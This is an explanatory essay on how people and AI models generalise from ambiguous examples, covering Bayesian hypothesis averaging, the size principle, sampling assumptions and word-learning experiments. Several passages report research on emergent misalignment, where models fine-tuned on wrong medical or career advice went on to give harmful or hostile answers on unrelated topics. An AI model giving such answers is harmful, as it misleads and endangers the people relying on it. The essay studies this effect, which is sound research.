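# Narrow and broad generalisation from ambiguous examples in people and AI models

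## What makes examples ambiguous

Generalisation is the step from cases a learner has seen to cases it has not. It is uncertain because a set of examples usually fits several rules, some covering little more than the examples and others covering much more. Psychologists have studied for decades how people choose among them. The same question now comes up in research on AI models, because developers shape a model's behaviour largely through examples and cannot show it every situation it will meet.

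*Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (Tenenbaum, 1999) describes a game in which a computer program accepts some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the others, according to a simple rule. The player sees a few numbers that the program accepts and has to work out which others it would accept. If the player sees 16, 8, 2 and 64, the rule could be "powers of two" or "even numbers". The two rules differ only on numbers the player has not seen, such as 10 or 88.

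Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chat model (trains it further on a small, specific dataset) on medical questions, each paired with a bad answer. The model could learn to give bad medical advice or to give bad advice in general, since every example fits both. The broader outcome does happen. In the experiments in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuning on wrong answers from any one of eight fields, including health, produced misaligned answers (roughly, harmful or hostile ones) to general test questions.

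### Hypotheses and their extensions

A *hypothesis* is a rule that the learner might think the examples illustrate. Its *extension* is the set of all cases it covers. Between 1 and 100, the extension of "even numbers" has 50 members. The extension of "powers of two" has six (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64) if 1 is excluded, as in *Bayesian concept learning* (Murphy, 2006), a set of teaching notes on Tenenbaum's work.

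Two hypotheses are *nested* when one covers every case that the other covers, and more. "Powers of two" is nested within "even numbers", which is nested within "all numbers up to 100". Many pairs are not nested, such as "even numbers" and "numbers under 80". Both fit the four examples, but 90 fits only the first and 33 fits only the second.

When one hypothesis is nested inside another, positive examples alone can correct a learner who guesses too narrowly but not one who guesses too broadly. If the program accepts all even numbers, a player who has guessed "powers of two" will eventually see a 10 or a 38 and have to give up that rule. But if the program accepts only powers of two, a player who has guessed "even numbers" will never see a contradiction, because every further example is also even. Only a negative example, such as the program rejecting 10, would rule out the broader hypothesis.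 The medical dataset likewise contains no good answers about tax or car repair, so nothing in it conflicts with "give bad advice".

There are also many more candidates than the two obvious ones. Tenenbaum mentions "all powers of two, except 32 or 4", which fits the examples but which nobody would guess. Any set of numbers that includes the four examples is a possible extension. Each of the other 96 numbers can be in or out, which gives 2^96 sets, or about 8 × 10^28. Each set that contains 32 but not 87 can be paired with a set of the same size that contains 87 but not 32. A learner with no preference between the sets in each pair would therefore have no reason to expect 32 more than 87. Murphy concludes more generally that a learner cannot generalise from a finite set of data at all without some restriction on the hypotheses.

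Every learner that generalises has an *inductive bias*, meaning whatever makes it prefer one rule over another that fits the data equally well. A person's bias may be a sense of which rules are natural, while a neural network's may come from its design, its training procedure or earlier training.

### Bayes' rule

Bayesian statistics offers a way to write such preferences down and to see what the examples add to them. It uses three quantities. The *prior* is how plausible a hypothesis is before the learner sees the examples. The *likelihood* is how probable the observed examples are if the hypothesis is true. The *posterior* is how plausible the hypothesis is once the learner has taken the examples into account. With h for a hypothesis and X for the examples, Bayes' rule connects them:

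P(h | X) = P(X | h) × P(h) / Σ P(X | h′) × P(h′)

The posterior probability of a hypothesis is its likelihood times its prior, divided by the sum of the same product over all the hypotheses under consideration. The division only makes the posteriors add up to one. It cancels when two hypotheses are compared, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the ratio of the likelihoods.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a player considers only our two rules and starts out thinking "even numbers" three times as plausible as "powers of two". If the four examples are equally probable under both rules, the odds stay at three to one and the examples have taught the player nothing about which rule is right. If the examples are thirty times as probable under "powers of two", the odds become ten to one in favour of "powers of two". The player can then predict new cases by adding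 up the posteriors of the rules that cover them. The number 32 falls under both rules, so its probability is 1. The number 88 falls only under "even numbers", so its probability is 1/11, or about 9%. (Murphy puts the actual likelihood ratio for these four examples at almost 5,000 to one, on the assumption that someone drew them at random from the true extension.)

The prior gives almost no weight to rules like "powers of two except 32", which fit the examples but seem very unnatural to people. The prior also reflects knowledge about the setting. Murphy's example uses the numbers 1200, 1500, 900 and 1400. Told that they come from an arithmetic rule, most people would expect 400 to fit and 1183 not to. Told that they are healthy cholesterol levels, people would expect the reverse. How ambiguous the numbers are therefore depends partly on the learner's prior knowledge. Murphy notes that this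 is a standing source of controversy about Bayesian methods, since a child and a mathematics professor can both reason correctly from the same examples and reach different answers because their priors differ.

### Where a language model meets examples

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Training adjusts these strengths, which are called *weights*. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the main stages of training.

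In *pretraining*, developers train the network on billions or trillions of pieces of text or other content over weeks or months. A language model mostly learns to predict what comes next in a text. The result is a "base model" that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller, specific dataset, such as the radiological images in the survey's example or the bad medical answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own outputs, and the training procedure rewards desirable ones and penalises undesirable ones. The reward may reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. The ambiguity here is slightly different, because several ways of behaving can earn the same reward.

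A model can also receive examples and instructions after training, in its prompt. A *system prompt* contains standing instructions placed before the user's message; a bank might use one to make a general chat model answer as its customer-service assistant. In *in-context learning*, a model picks up a rule from examples in the prompt. Neither changes the model's weights, so the effect lasts only while the text remains in the prompt.

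The number game needs almost no changes to work as a test of in-context learning. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-mini 255 sets of examples and asked whether each number from 1 to 100 belonged to the same concept. They repeated this ten times and compared the results with existing human answers. After a single example, the model mostly accepted that number and little else. People also accepted some nearby numbers and some that shared an arithmetic property, such as other multiples of five. With three examples, both the model and people tended to favour arithmetic rules. The three other models in the study (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and a small Llama model) generalised less systematically than o1-mini. All four models are now old, and I can't say reliably how current ones would behave.

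### Two meanings of "narrow"

People who write about generalisation use "narrow" in two senses. It can describe a *rule* that covers few cases ("powers of two" is narrower than "even numbers") or a *behaviour* that appears in few contexts, such as a model giving bad advice about medicine but good advice about everything else.

A rule with a larger extension allows more possible examples. The numbers 10, 38 and 90 could have come up as examples if the program accepts all even numbers, but not if it accepts only powers of two. This is why four powers of two in a row can count as evidence for the narrower rule.

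The range of contexts concerns what the learner does on inputs it has not seen, which researchers test by asking new questions. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) includes such a test on OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, after fine-tuning on wrong career advice. Across 44 test questions, bad answers were generally most common on matters of safety and harm, which the paper treats as closest to the training data. They also appeared, at lower rates, on everyday personal advice and on questions about the model's own character and outlook. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise describe the spread as broad but uneven. Breadth in this sense is a matter of degree, and whether a result counts as "narrow" or "broad" depends partly on which questions the researcher asked.

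In the number game the two meanings agree, because a player who settles on the smaller rule also says yes to fewer new numbers. They differ for the medical dataset. A chat model answers every question, so a full statement of what it has learned has to cover all of them. The right response to a tax question is a good answer under the rule "give bad medical advice, and otherwise answer well", but a bad answer under "give bad advice". Each rule therefore covers question-and-answer pairs that the other excludes, so the two sets of pairs are not nested. The rules are nested only if one counts just the occasions on which bad advice appears.

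Someone reading a dataset of bad answers to thousands of medical questions might doubt that the point was bad advice in general, because they would then expect questions about other subjects, such as cars. This reasoning treats the choice of questions as evidence. A learner that takes the questions as given cannot reason this way, because it considers only how well each rule accounts for the answers. The narrow rule (give bad medical advice) and the broad rule (give bad advice on any subject) lead to the same bad answers to these questions. Their likelihoods are therefore equal, and the odds stay where the prior put them, however many medical questions are added. Whether the behaviour stays in medicine depends on the learner's inductive bias.

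Generalisation can also be broad in extension but narrow in the range of contexts where it applies. For example, a model might learn the broader rule, "even numbers", from a set of worksheets but apply it only when a prompt looks like a worksheet.

### Which reading is right

The *narrow reading* of a set of examples is the generalisation that stays close to them, and the *broad reading* is the one that extends well beyond them. In the number game, one of the readings is correct because the program has a rule, and the player can check their reading against it. A dataset for a chat model has no hidden program, so the right reading is whatever the developer wanted, which varies from case to case.

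Honesty is the clearest case for the broad reading. A developer can train a model to be honest in only a limited number of conversations but wants it to be honest in all of them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company's Claude models should behave, calls for "high standards of honesty" and for behaviour that is safe and beneficial "across all circumstances". A company spokesperson similarly told Fortune (2026) that models must generalise broad principles rather than mechanically follow rules if they are to use good judgment in novel situations.

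The same tendency is unwelcome when the examples contain a fault. Anthropic gives the example of a rule that looks harmless, "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". If a model is trained to follow this rule even when doing so does not serve the person, Anthropic fears the model may come to see itself as something that cares more about covering itself than about the people it talks to. Anthropic presents this as a risk, not a measured result, but says its current understanding is that training even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how the model sees itself.

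Sometimes a developer wants something between narrow and broad generalisation. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that writes realistic but incorrect medical advice, which a medical school could use to test its students. To be useful, the model would have to make convincing errors about diseases and patients it has not seen, but grade the students' answers truthfully. A dataset of only bad advice does not show when the model should stop misleading and tell the truth. Adding some correctly graded answers would at least give it examples that conflict with "always mislead".

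## The size principle and the assumption behind it

Positive examples can make a player doubt "even numbers" when the rule is "powers of two", even though they cannot refute it. Four numbers picked at random from the even numbers would usually include one that isn't a power of two, such as 38 or 90. If all four are powers of two, either this is a rare coincidence or the rule is narrower than the player thought.

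The *size principle* quantifies this suspicion. If examples are drawn at random from the true extension, each new example that fits both a smaller and a larger hypothesis raises the odds of the smaller one relative to the larger.

### From random draws to a formula

Suppose a hypothesis h is true and covers |h| numbers. If each of those numbers has the same chance of coming up as an example, that chance is 1/|h|. Numbers outside the extension cannot come up at all. If the draws are also independent of one another, their probabilities multiply, so the likelihood of n examples is

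P(X | h) = (1/|h|)^n if h covers all the examples, and 0 otherwise.

Each number goes back into the pool after it is drawn, so it can come up more than once. *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning* (Tenenbaum, 1998) explains that small hypotheses have an advantage because every hypothesis spreads a total probability of 1 over the cases it covers, so one that covers fewer cases gives each a higher probability.

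In the number game, "powers of two" covers 6 numbers and "even numbers" covers 50. The number 16 has a probability of 1/6 under the narrow rule and 1/50 under the broad one, a ratio of about 8.3. Each further power of two multiplies the ratio by 8.3, giving about 69 after two examples, 579 after three and 4,800 after four. Equivalently, 12% of the even numbers are powers of two, so four random even numbers would all be powers of two about once in 4,800 tries.

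Under the size principle, the player who started out thinking "even numbers" three times as plausible as "powers of two" favours "powers of two" by 2.8 to 1 after one example and by about 1,600 to 1 after four.

The hypotheses do not have to be nested. "Numbers under 80" has 79 members and also includes 16, 8, 2 and 64. After those four examples, the likelihood of "even numbers" is about six times that of "numbers under 80".

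Tenenbaum first worked out the principle for measurements rather than whole numbers. In his example, healthy levels of cholesterol and insulin each lie between an unknown minimum and maximum, and the two ranges form a rectangle on a graph. Size means the area of the rectangle, or the length of the range if there is only one measurement.

Suppose several healthy patients have cholesterol levels running from 150 to 200. That range has length 50, and the range from 140 to 210 has length 70, so each patient's reading is 1.4 times as likely under the narrower range. For all the readings together, the ratio is 3.8 with four patients and 57 with twelve. If the readings ran only from 150 to 160, adding the same margin of 10 on each side would triple the length, and four patients would give a ratio of 81. So the case against generalising far beyond the examples is stronger when there are more examples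 and when they lie close together.

### Why size alone cannot decide

The rule "powers of two except 32" covers only five numbers, including all four examples. Each example is 1.2 times as likely under this rule as under "powers of two", so the four together are about 2.1 times as likely. As Murphy points out, under the odd rule the absence of 32 is not a small coincidence that needs explaining.

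Tenenbaum's hypothesis "all powers of two, except 32 or 4" covers only the examples themselves, 2, 8, 16 and 64. Its likelihood is about five times that of "powers of two", and no hypothesis can have a higher one, because no smaller set contains all four examples. A learner that considered every possible set of numbers and judged them by likelihood alone would never expect a new number to fit.

Only the prior prevents this. If a player initially thinks "powers of two" is a thousand times as plausible as "powers of two except 32", the odds after four examples are still about 480 to 1 in favour of "powers of two". But if 32 kept failing to appear, the odds would be about even after 38 draws. That seems reasonable, since 38 draws from the six powers of two would miss 32 only about once in a thousand tries.

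A strong prior can also keep a broad rule in favour for a while. A player who initially thought "even numbers" a million times as plausible as "powers of two" would still favour "even numbers" after six powers of two in a row, and would switch to "powers of two" at the seventh.

### Small and simple are different things

Murphy calls the size principle a form of Ockham's razor, the advice to pick the simplest explanation that fits the data, and describes the smaller hypothesis as the simpler one. I think this treats two different properties as one. A hypothesis's size is the number of cases it covers, while its simplicity is how briefly it can be stated. "All numbers up to 100" is very simple and as large as possible. "Powers of two except 32" is smaller than "powers of two" but more complicated. In Bayes' rule, size enters through the likelihood, and any preference for simple rules has to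 come from the prior.

Murphy's prior for the number game shows the difference. It covers 40 mathematical rules and 5,050 intervals, such as "numbers from 20 to 26". It divides two thirds of the probability equally among the rules and the rest among the intervals, so any one rule starts out about 250 times as probable as any one interval.

Suppose the examples are 20 and 26. The interval from 20 to 26 has 7 members and "even numbers" has 50, so the examples are about 51 times as likely under the interval. That is not enough to make up for the interval's lower prior. If 22 and 24 are then added, the likelihood ratio grows to about 2,600, and the interval becomes roughly 10 times as probable as "even numbers".

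*Bayesian Models of Inductive Generalization* (Sanjana and Tenenbaum, 2002) describes a model in which size and simplicity regularly conflict. The learner hears that certain mammals can catch an invented disease and has to judge which others can catch it. Sanjana and Tenenbaum ran clustering algorithms on people's judgments of how similar ten mammals are, which produced a tree of 19 clusters, from single species up to all ten. Each hypothesis is one of these clusters or a combination of two or three, since a disease might affect two unrelated groups.

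The prior treats each cluster as having some small chance q of being susceptible. For a hypothesis made of k clusters,

P(h) ∝ (q / (1 − q))^k.

Every extra cluster therefore makes a hypothesis less plausible. The likelihood follows the size principle, with size meaning the number of species.

Now suppose the known cases are one cow and one squirrel. "All ten mammals" is a single cluster of ten species, while "only cows and squirrels" is two clusters of one species each. If q is 0.01 (my number), the extra cluster lowers the prior probability of the smaller hypothesis by a factor of 99. Its likelihood is 25 times as high, so "all ten mammals" is still more probable, by about 4 to 1. Another sick cow and another sick squirrel raise the likelihood ratio to 625, which makes "only cows and squirrels" more probable by about 6 to 1.

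A learner in this model could cover any set of examples with one big cluster if simplicity were its only criterion, or just list the species it had seen if size were its only criterion.

### Averaging over the hypotheses

Several hypotheses usually remain possible after the learner has seen the examples. A Bayesian learner does not have to pick one, because it calculates the probability that a new case belongs to the concept by adding the posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses that include that case. Tenenbaum calls this *hypothesis averaging*.

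The table below does this for a player who considers only "powers of two", "even numbers" and "all numbers up to 100", and finds them equally plausible at the start. The last column shows the results if the likelihood depends only on whether a rule fits the examples, not on the rule's size.

| New number | After 16 | After 16, 8, 2 and 64 | Size ignored, after either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
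| 88 | 15% | 0.02% | 67% |
| 87 | 5% | 0.001% | 33% |

The player is already fairly confident after one example because there are so few hypotheses. If there were thousands, many hypotheses of similar size would share the probability after one number, and the player's predictions would be much less certain.

Predictions sharpen faster when the smallest hypothesis is much smaller than its rivals. Tenenbaum contrasts the four powers of two with the examples 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit no obvious mathematical rule. The tightest interval, 16 to 23, has eight members, and the interval from 15 to 24 has ten, so after four examples their likelihoods differ by a factor of only 2.4. Many overlapping intervals therefore keep some weight, and the probability that a new number belongs with the examples falls gradually with its distance from them. The same calculation that produces an almost all-or-nothing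 rule for the powers of two produces something closer to a judgment of similarity here.

Ranges of measurements have a neat formula for this. Suppose n examples span a range r, and the prior treats all locations alike and is proportional to 1/size. For two or more examples, the probability that the true range also includes a point at distance d beyond them is

(r / (r + d))^(n − 1).

In the cholesterol example, r is 50. If the observed range stays the same, a reading 10 points beyond it has an 83% chance of being healthy after two patients, 58% after four and 13% after twelve.

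An older method, which Tenenbaum calls MIN, picks the smallest hypothesis that fits the examples. In Murphy's short list of 30 number rules, the smallest one that covers 16 is "powers of four", so MIN would accept 4 and 64 with complete confidence and reject 8. Once 8 and 2 appeared as examples, it would switch to "powers of two". Unlike the averaging learner, which starts broad and narrows, MIN starts narrow and widens as examples contradict it.

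### What the argument assumes

The derivation needs four premises:

1. The learner has a fixed set of hypotheses, and the true one is among them.
2. Every hypothesis in the set has a prior above zero.
3. The examples are independent draws.
4. The draws come from the true extension, with every member equally likely.

For two hypotheses that both cover all the examples, it follows that

posterior odds of h₁ to h₂ = prior odds × (|h₂| / |h₁|)^n.

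The prior odds stay fixed, while the likelihood ratio changes exponentially with the number of examples, n. With enough examples, the learner will settle on the true hypothesis whatever the prior odds were.

If the true rule is missing from the set, the learner can become very confident in a wrong one. Suppose the program accepts the powers of two and also 10, and the player considers only the three rules in the table. When 10 comes up, it rules out "powers of two". Every draw after that favours "even numbers" over "all numbers", so the player becomes steadily surer of a rule the program does not follow. Giving a hypothesis a prior of zero has the same effect as leaving it out, because no evidence can then raise its probability.

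The size principle has n in its exponent because it assumes that the n examples are drawn independently. Navarro, Dry and Lee (2012), in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, give the example of someone learning how strong beer is. The first two beers are both Victoria Bitter, at 4.6% alcohol, and the next two are other Australian beers at 4.6% and 4.5%. Treating these as four independent draws would give strong evidence that all beers lie between 4% and 5%. But the second Victoria Bitter adds no information because it is the same beer as the first, and the other two are not independent draws either, since pubs that serve one of these brands often serve the others. A sensible drinker would therefore not be astonished to find a beer well outside that range, such as Duvel, a Belgian beer at 8.5%.

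In the number game, if the last three examples were copies of the first, the ratio would stay at 8.3. Dependence between examples can also strengthen the evidence. If the program never repeated a number, four powers of two would favour the narrow rule by about 15,000 to 1, because each draw would remove a larger share of the smaller pool.

The requirement that every member be equally likely to be chosen is easy to overlook. Suppose a friend who likes computers is choosing from the even numbers and picks a power of two half the time. Each power of two then has a probability of 1/12 under "even numbers" instead of 1/50. Four powers of two therefore favour the narrow rule, "powers of two", by only 16 to 1, even though all the examples were chosen from the even numbers.

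### When the rule does not choose the examples

Suppose instead that the examples are not drawn from the true extension. The player picks 16, 8, 2 and 64 to test, and the program accepts all four. The player would have picked those numbers whatever the rule was, so the choice is equally probable under every hypothesis. The program's answers have probability 1 under both "powers of two" and "even numbers". The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and it would still be 1 after a hundred accepted powers of two.

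Psychologists call this *weak sampling*, and drawing examples from the true extension *strong sampling*. Roger Shepard built his theory of generalisation on weak sampling in the 1980s, and Tenenbaum notes that machine learning researchers independently arrived at the same approach. He considers weak sampling natural when the learner or some random process chooses cases for a teacher to label, but a poor model of learning from examples someone has deliberately provided.

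Murphy explains the difference by identifying which part of the process produced the coincidence. If a random number generator proposes four powers of two in a row and the program accepts them, the coincidence is in the generator's output and doesn't show which of the two rules the program follows. The learner that took the medical questions as given and looked only at the answers was in the same position.

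The player can still learn under weak sampling, because some numbers will get a "no". If the rule is "powers of two", 44 of the numbers from 1 to 100 are even but not accepted, so a number picked at random has a 44% chance of refuting "even numbers". Learning is difficult when every number the player tries happens to fit both rules.

A list containing only accepted numbers could have been produced either way. If the generator picks numbers at random from 1 to 100 and someone passes on only those that the program accepts, every accepted number has the same chance of reaching the player, which amounts to strong sampling. So the player needs to know how the list was produced, including what someone may have removed from it.

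The last column of the table above shows weak sampling with equal priors. Murphy uses the same three rules to show that a learner with these assumptions gives 88 a two-thirds chance and 87 a one-third chance, and that more examples fitting all three rules do not improve these figures. A better prior would change the figures, but more such examples would still not affect them.

Similarly, if the prior for the length of the healthy range falls off exponentially, with a typical length of 50, a reading 10 points beyond the examples has an 82% chance of being healthy. That chance stays the same whether the examples come from two patients or fifty, and however closely their readings cluster.

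### Between strong and weak sampling

Real examples often lie somewhere between these extremes. The beer drinker has learned something from four beers, but less than four independent draws would have shown. Navarro and colleagues model this by supposing that each observation has a probability θ of being strongly sampled and a probability 1 − θ of being weakly sampled. With |𝒳| for the number of possible cases, the likelihood of one observation x is

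P(x, x ∈ h | h, θ) = (1 − θ) × 1/|𝒳| + θ × 1/|h| if h covers x, and 0 otherwise.

This is strong sampling at θ = 1 and weak sampling at θ = 0, where every hypothesis that covers x gets the same likelihood. In the number game |𝒳| is 100, and the ratio in favour of "powers of two" over "even numbers" is as follows.

| θ | After one example | After four examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1.15 | 1.7 |
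| 0.1 | 2.3 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 5.9 | 1,200 |
| 1 | 8.3 | 4,800 |

A fairly sceptical learner still comes to favour the narrow rule strongly. At θ = 0.1, ten powers of two favour it by a ratio of about 4,800, the same as four do under full strong sampling. The ratio is this large because the two rules differ so much in size.

In Navarro and colleagues' own illustration, the sampling assumption makes much less difference. A learner knows that Singapore and Cairns are in the tropics and wonders whether Brisbane is too. Of ten candidate bands of latitude, five include both known cities, and four of those five also include Brisbane. If the learner initially considers all the bands equally plausible, the probability that Brisbane is in the tropics is 80% under weak sampling, 77% at θ = 0.33 and 75% under strong sampling.

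As a first approximation, Navarro and colleagues also suggest treating n observations as only θn independent ones. With θ = 0.5, four examples would count as two, and the ratio would be 69 rather than the 1,200 given by the full formula. The formula gives a higher ratio because it does not fix which observations were informative. If "powers of two" is true, each power of two on the list has a 94% chance of having come from the strong half of the mixture.

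It is hard to tell from a single set of predictions which kind of sampling a learner assumes. One player might assume strong sampling and start with equal priors, while another assumes weak sampling but has a prior proportional to 1/size. After seeing one power of two, both favour "powers of two" over "even numbers" by 8.3 to 1, and they make identical predictions about every new number. After seeing four, the first player favours "powers of two" by 4,800 to 1, while the second still favours it by 8.3 to 1. Navarro and colleagues make the same point about ranges, which is why they had each participant answer the same questions three times, with more examples each time.

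## Whether people follow the size principle

In most tests of whether people follow the size principle, an experimenter adds examples that fit both a narrow and a broad hypothesis, then checks whether people become less willing to generalise beyond the narrow one. Someone who only rejects hypotheses that the examples contradict would have no reason to do so.

### One Dalmatian or three

The best-known test is in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007), which studied how adults and four-year-olds choose among nested hypotheses about what a made-up word means. For example, if someone points at a Dalmatian and calls it "a fep", the word could mean Dalmatians, dogs or animals.

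The objects were animals, vehicles and vegetables. Participants saw either one labelled object, such as a Dalmatian, or three, such as three Dalmatians, three dogs of different breeds or three different animals. They then picked out the other feps from a set of 24 objects, which contained two other Dalmatians, two dogs of other breeds, four other animals, and sixteen vehicles and vegetables.

People tended to extend the word to dogs in general after seeing one Dalmatian, but generalised more narrowly after seeing three. When the three examples were dogs of different breeds, both adults and children were more inclined to apply the word to all dogs than after a single example.

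Some invented numbers show how the size principle produces this pattern. Suppose there are ten times as many dogs as Dalmatians, and the learner initially considers "dogs" twenty times as plausible a meaning as "Dalmatians" because new words usually name familiar everyday categories. Seeing one Dalmatian as an example is ten times as likely if the word means "Dalmatians", so "dogs" is still twice as plausible. Seeing three Dalmatians is a thousand times as likely under the narrow meaning, which makes "Dalmatians" fifty times as plausible as "dogs".

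Xu and Tenenbaum argue that the two main rival theories of word learning can't explain the narrowing. On one theory, children eliminate meanings that don't fit the examples, but three Dalmatians rule out no more meanings than one does. On the other, children learn associations between words and features. But every fep they have seen has all the features of both a dog and a Dalmatian, so both sets of features occur with the word 100% of the time, whether after one example or three.

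The result with three different breeds counts against the simpler explanation that people just assume a new word names an everyday category such as "dog". Someone who firmly assumed this would be sure of the answer after one Dalmatian, so seeing a poodle and a beagle as well would not make them more confident. People did become more confident, which suggests that they had still considered "Dalmatians" a possible meaning.

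### Does the timing matter?

Xu and Tenenbaum call the narrowing a response to a "suspicious coincidence". In *Learning words in space and time*, Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) proposed that it comes from attention and memory instead. People who see three Dalmatians side by side tend to compare them, which could make shared details, such as the spots, stand out. If so, the effect should depend on seeing the dogs together.

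When Spencer and colleagues showed the examples one at a time instead of all at once, the narrowing disappeared or even reversed. The size principle gives no reason to expect this difference, because three random draws from the feps are equally strong evidence whether the learner sees them together or one after another.

Later experiments did not find this dependence on timing. An unpublished replication with 511 online participants (Goldberg, Emberson and Treves, 2015, *Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation (1) or identical exemplars (2), modulates the effect*) found narrowing whether the examples appeared one at a time or all together. It also made no difference whether the three examples were identical or distinct. This is a slight problem for a strict reading of the size principle, since a second picture of the same dog should add little evidence. However,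 participants may have taken the identical pictures to show different dogs that looked alike.

In *Still suspicious*, Lewis and Frank (2018) ran twelve studies, varying the details that differed between the earlier experiments. The effect appeared with both simultaneous and sequential examples, but it was sensitive to the order of the trials, which had also differed between the two laboratories. They attributed the order effect to pragmatics, meaning what participants infer about why the experimenter is showing them something. For instance, a person who has just learned several words from single examples may well wonder why the next word comes with three.

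In a follow-up with the same main title, *Learning words in space and time* (2021), Jenkins and colleagues present a formal model of the attention-and-memory account and argue that the effect is influenced by factors outside the Bayesian account. I think the basic finding survives, since adults do narrow their generalisation after three similar examples, even when they don't see them together. The effect of trial order is harder to interpret. The likelihood formula doesn't include earlier trials, but those trials could easily affect a learner's beliefs about why the examples were chosen.

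### Whether it matters who chose the examples

The Dalmatian experiment can't show why people narrow their generalisations. If the size principle is the reason, the narrowing should disappear under weak sampling, when people think someone picked the examples without regard to the word.

In a second study from 2007, *Sensitivity to Sampling in Bayesian Word Learning*, the same two researchers let either a knowledgeable teacher or the learners choose the objects to be named. Both adults and children applied the word more narrowly when the teacher chose. The theory predicts this, because a teacher who knows the word picks objects that it covers, while a learner has to pick objects without knowing whether it covers them.

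In *Infants Consider Both the Sample and the Sampling Process in Inductive Generalization*, Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010) tried a version without words on infants who averaged 15 months old. An experimenter took blue balls from a box of blue and yellow balls and squeezed them to make them squeak. The infant then got a yellow ball, and the researchers watched whether the infant squeezed it too. After seeing three blue balls squeak, infants were less likely to squeeze the yellow ball if most of the balls in the box were yellow than if most were blue.

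The size principle explains the difference. Suppose the experimenter is drawing from the balls that squeak. If a quarter of the balls are blue, each blue ball drawn is four times as likely under the narrow rule, "blue balls squeak", as under the broad rule, "all the balls squeak", so three blue balls favour the narrow rule by 64 to 1. If three quarters of the balls are blue, they favour it by only 2.4 to 1. The infants followed this pattern when nothing indicated how the balls had been chosen, and they adjusted when the experimenter gave clear cues about the sampling.

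Adults judging written arguments were less consistent. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, gave 41 university students pairs of arguments about raccoons. For example, the premise of one argument might be that lions secrete uric acid crystals, and the conclusion that raccoons do too. The other argument would have the same conclusion, but its premises would cover house cats and tigers as well as lions. Participants rated which argument was stronger on a scale from 1 to 7.

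If the three animals are random draws from those that secrete the crystals, it is suspicious that all three are cats. A learner who follows the size principle might therefore trust the longer argument less than the shorter one. Older theories of such judgments, based on similarity or shared features, never predict this preference for the shorter argument.

Fernbach varied the story about how the facts were found. In the strong-sampling version, two students writing papers about raccoons had a book with a section for each property, and they turned to random pages in the section for the relevant property. In the weak-sampling version, the students chose an animal and checked whether it had the property. A third group got the usual instructions, with no explanation of how the facts were found.

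| Instructions | Longer argument preferred |
| --- | --- |
| Strong sampling | 43% |
| Weak sampling | about 73% |
| Sampling left open | about 66% |

The story had a statistically significant effect in the direction the Bayesian account predicts. But even in the strong-sampling group, participants preferred the shorter argument only 30% of the time. Fernbach concludes that people are sometimes sensitive to sampling but don't follow the size principle consistently. He raises the possibility that most people judge by a quick sense of similarity and only a minority make the effort to think about where the facts came from.

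The preference for longer arguments is weaker evidence against the size principle than it looks, because a learner who follows the principle can also have this preference. The extra animals make "all carnivores" less likely relative to "all cats", but they also rule out "only lions". Suppose the learner initially considers these three hypotheses equally plausible, and they cover 20, 10 and 1 species (invented numbers). Under strong sampling, the probability that raccoons have the property is about 4% after lions alone and 11% after all three cats. The difference between Fernbach's groups is a cleaner test, though each group had only 13 or 14 people.

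The group that was told nothing about how the examples were chosen behaved much like the weak-sampling group. So, at least in this task, people do not seem to assume strong sampling unless someone gives them a reason to.

### How much people differ

Averages can hide a mixture of people who narrow a lot and people who don't narrow at all, so Navarro and colleagues analysed each participant separately. In their first experiment, they asked 22 students about the temperatures at which a bacterium survives, the soil acidity that produces a certain flower colour and the hours at which a nocturnal animal forages. Participants saw a few known cases marked on a line and judged how likely other points were to qualify. They then saw more cases and judged the same points again, making 216 judgments each in total.

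Each time added examples left an edge of the observed range unchanged, students lowered their probability for points beyond that edge by an average of only 2.3 percentage points. The fall was statistically significant, and 17 of the 22 students showed it. A second experiment, which used confidence ratings from 20 people, found a drop equivalent to 3.0 points.

These effects are small. In the formula for ranges in the previous section, a point beyond the edge by a fifth of the observed range has a 48% chance of qualifying after five examples and a 19% chance after ten. The average chance over many points would fall less, since distant points start with a chance near zero, but most participants clearly narrowed their generalisations less than full strong sampling would imply.

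Navarro and colleagues also estimated each person's θ, the share of examples the person seems to treat as strongly sampled. Their model fitted individual judgments well, with a median correlation of 0.77 in the first experiment and 0.90 in the second. Most estimates were well below 1, but they varied widely. On the bacterium problem, one student's best-fitting value was 0.02 and another's was 0.47. Their answers were similar after three examples but diverged as they saw more. On the foraging problem, two other students both had a value of 1 but began with different priors, and their answers converged.

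The same person could also have different values on different problems. In the first experiment, values of θ tended to be higher on the foraging problem, which gave people one example, then three, then five. The other two problems gave three, then five, then ten. The second experiment separated the stories from the sets of numbers, and the numbers seemed to matter more, though the evidence was borderline (p = 0.06).

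That experiment also tested whether a story could change people's sampling assumptions. Participants imagined themselves as explorers in the tropics. Some read that a local guide had given them tasty fruit, which implies strong sampling because a helpful guide would pick good examples. Others read that they had gathered the fruit themselves, more or less at random. The story had no detectable effect on θ. Navarro and colleagues suspect that the hint was too subtle and that a more obvious difference in procedure would have worked. That seems plausible given the study in which learners chose objects for themselves, but the result also means that people don't reliably draw the right conclusion from a description of how the examples arose.

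### One category or two

Research on how people sort objects into categories appears to contradict the size principle. In those experiments, showing people more examples of a category usually makes them put more new objects into it.

A standard explanation is that people remember every example and compare new objects with all of them. In the simplest version of this account,

P(A) = S_A / (S_A + S_B),

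where S_A is the new object's total similarity to the examples of category A, and S_B its total similarity to those of B. Take an object that is equally similar to every example. With four examples of each category, it has a 50% chance of going into A. With twelve examples of A and four of B, the chance is 75%.

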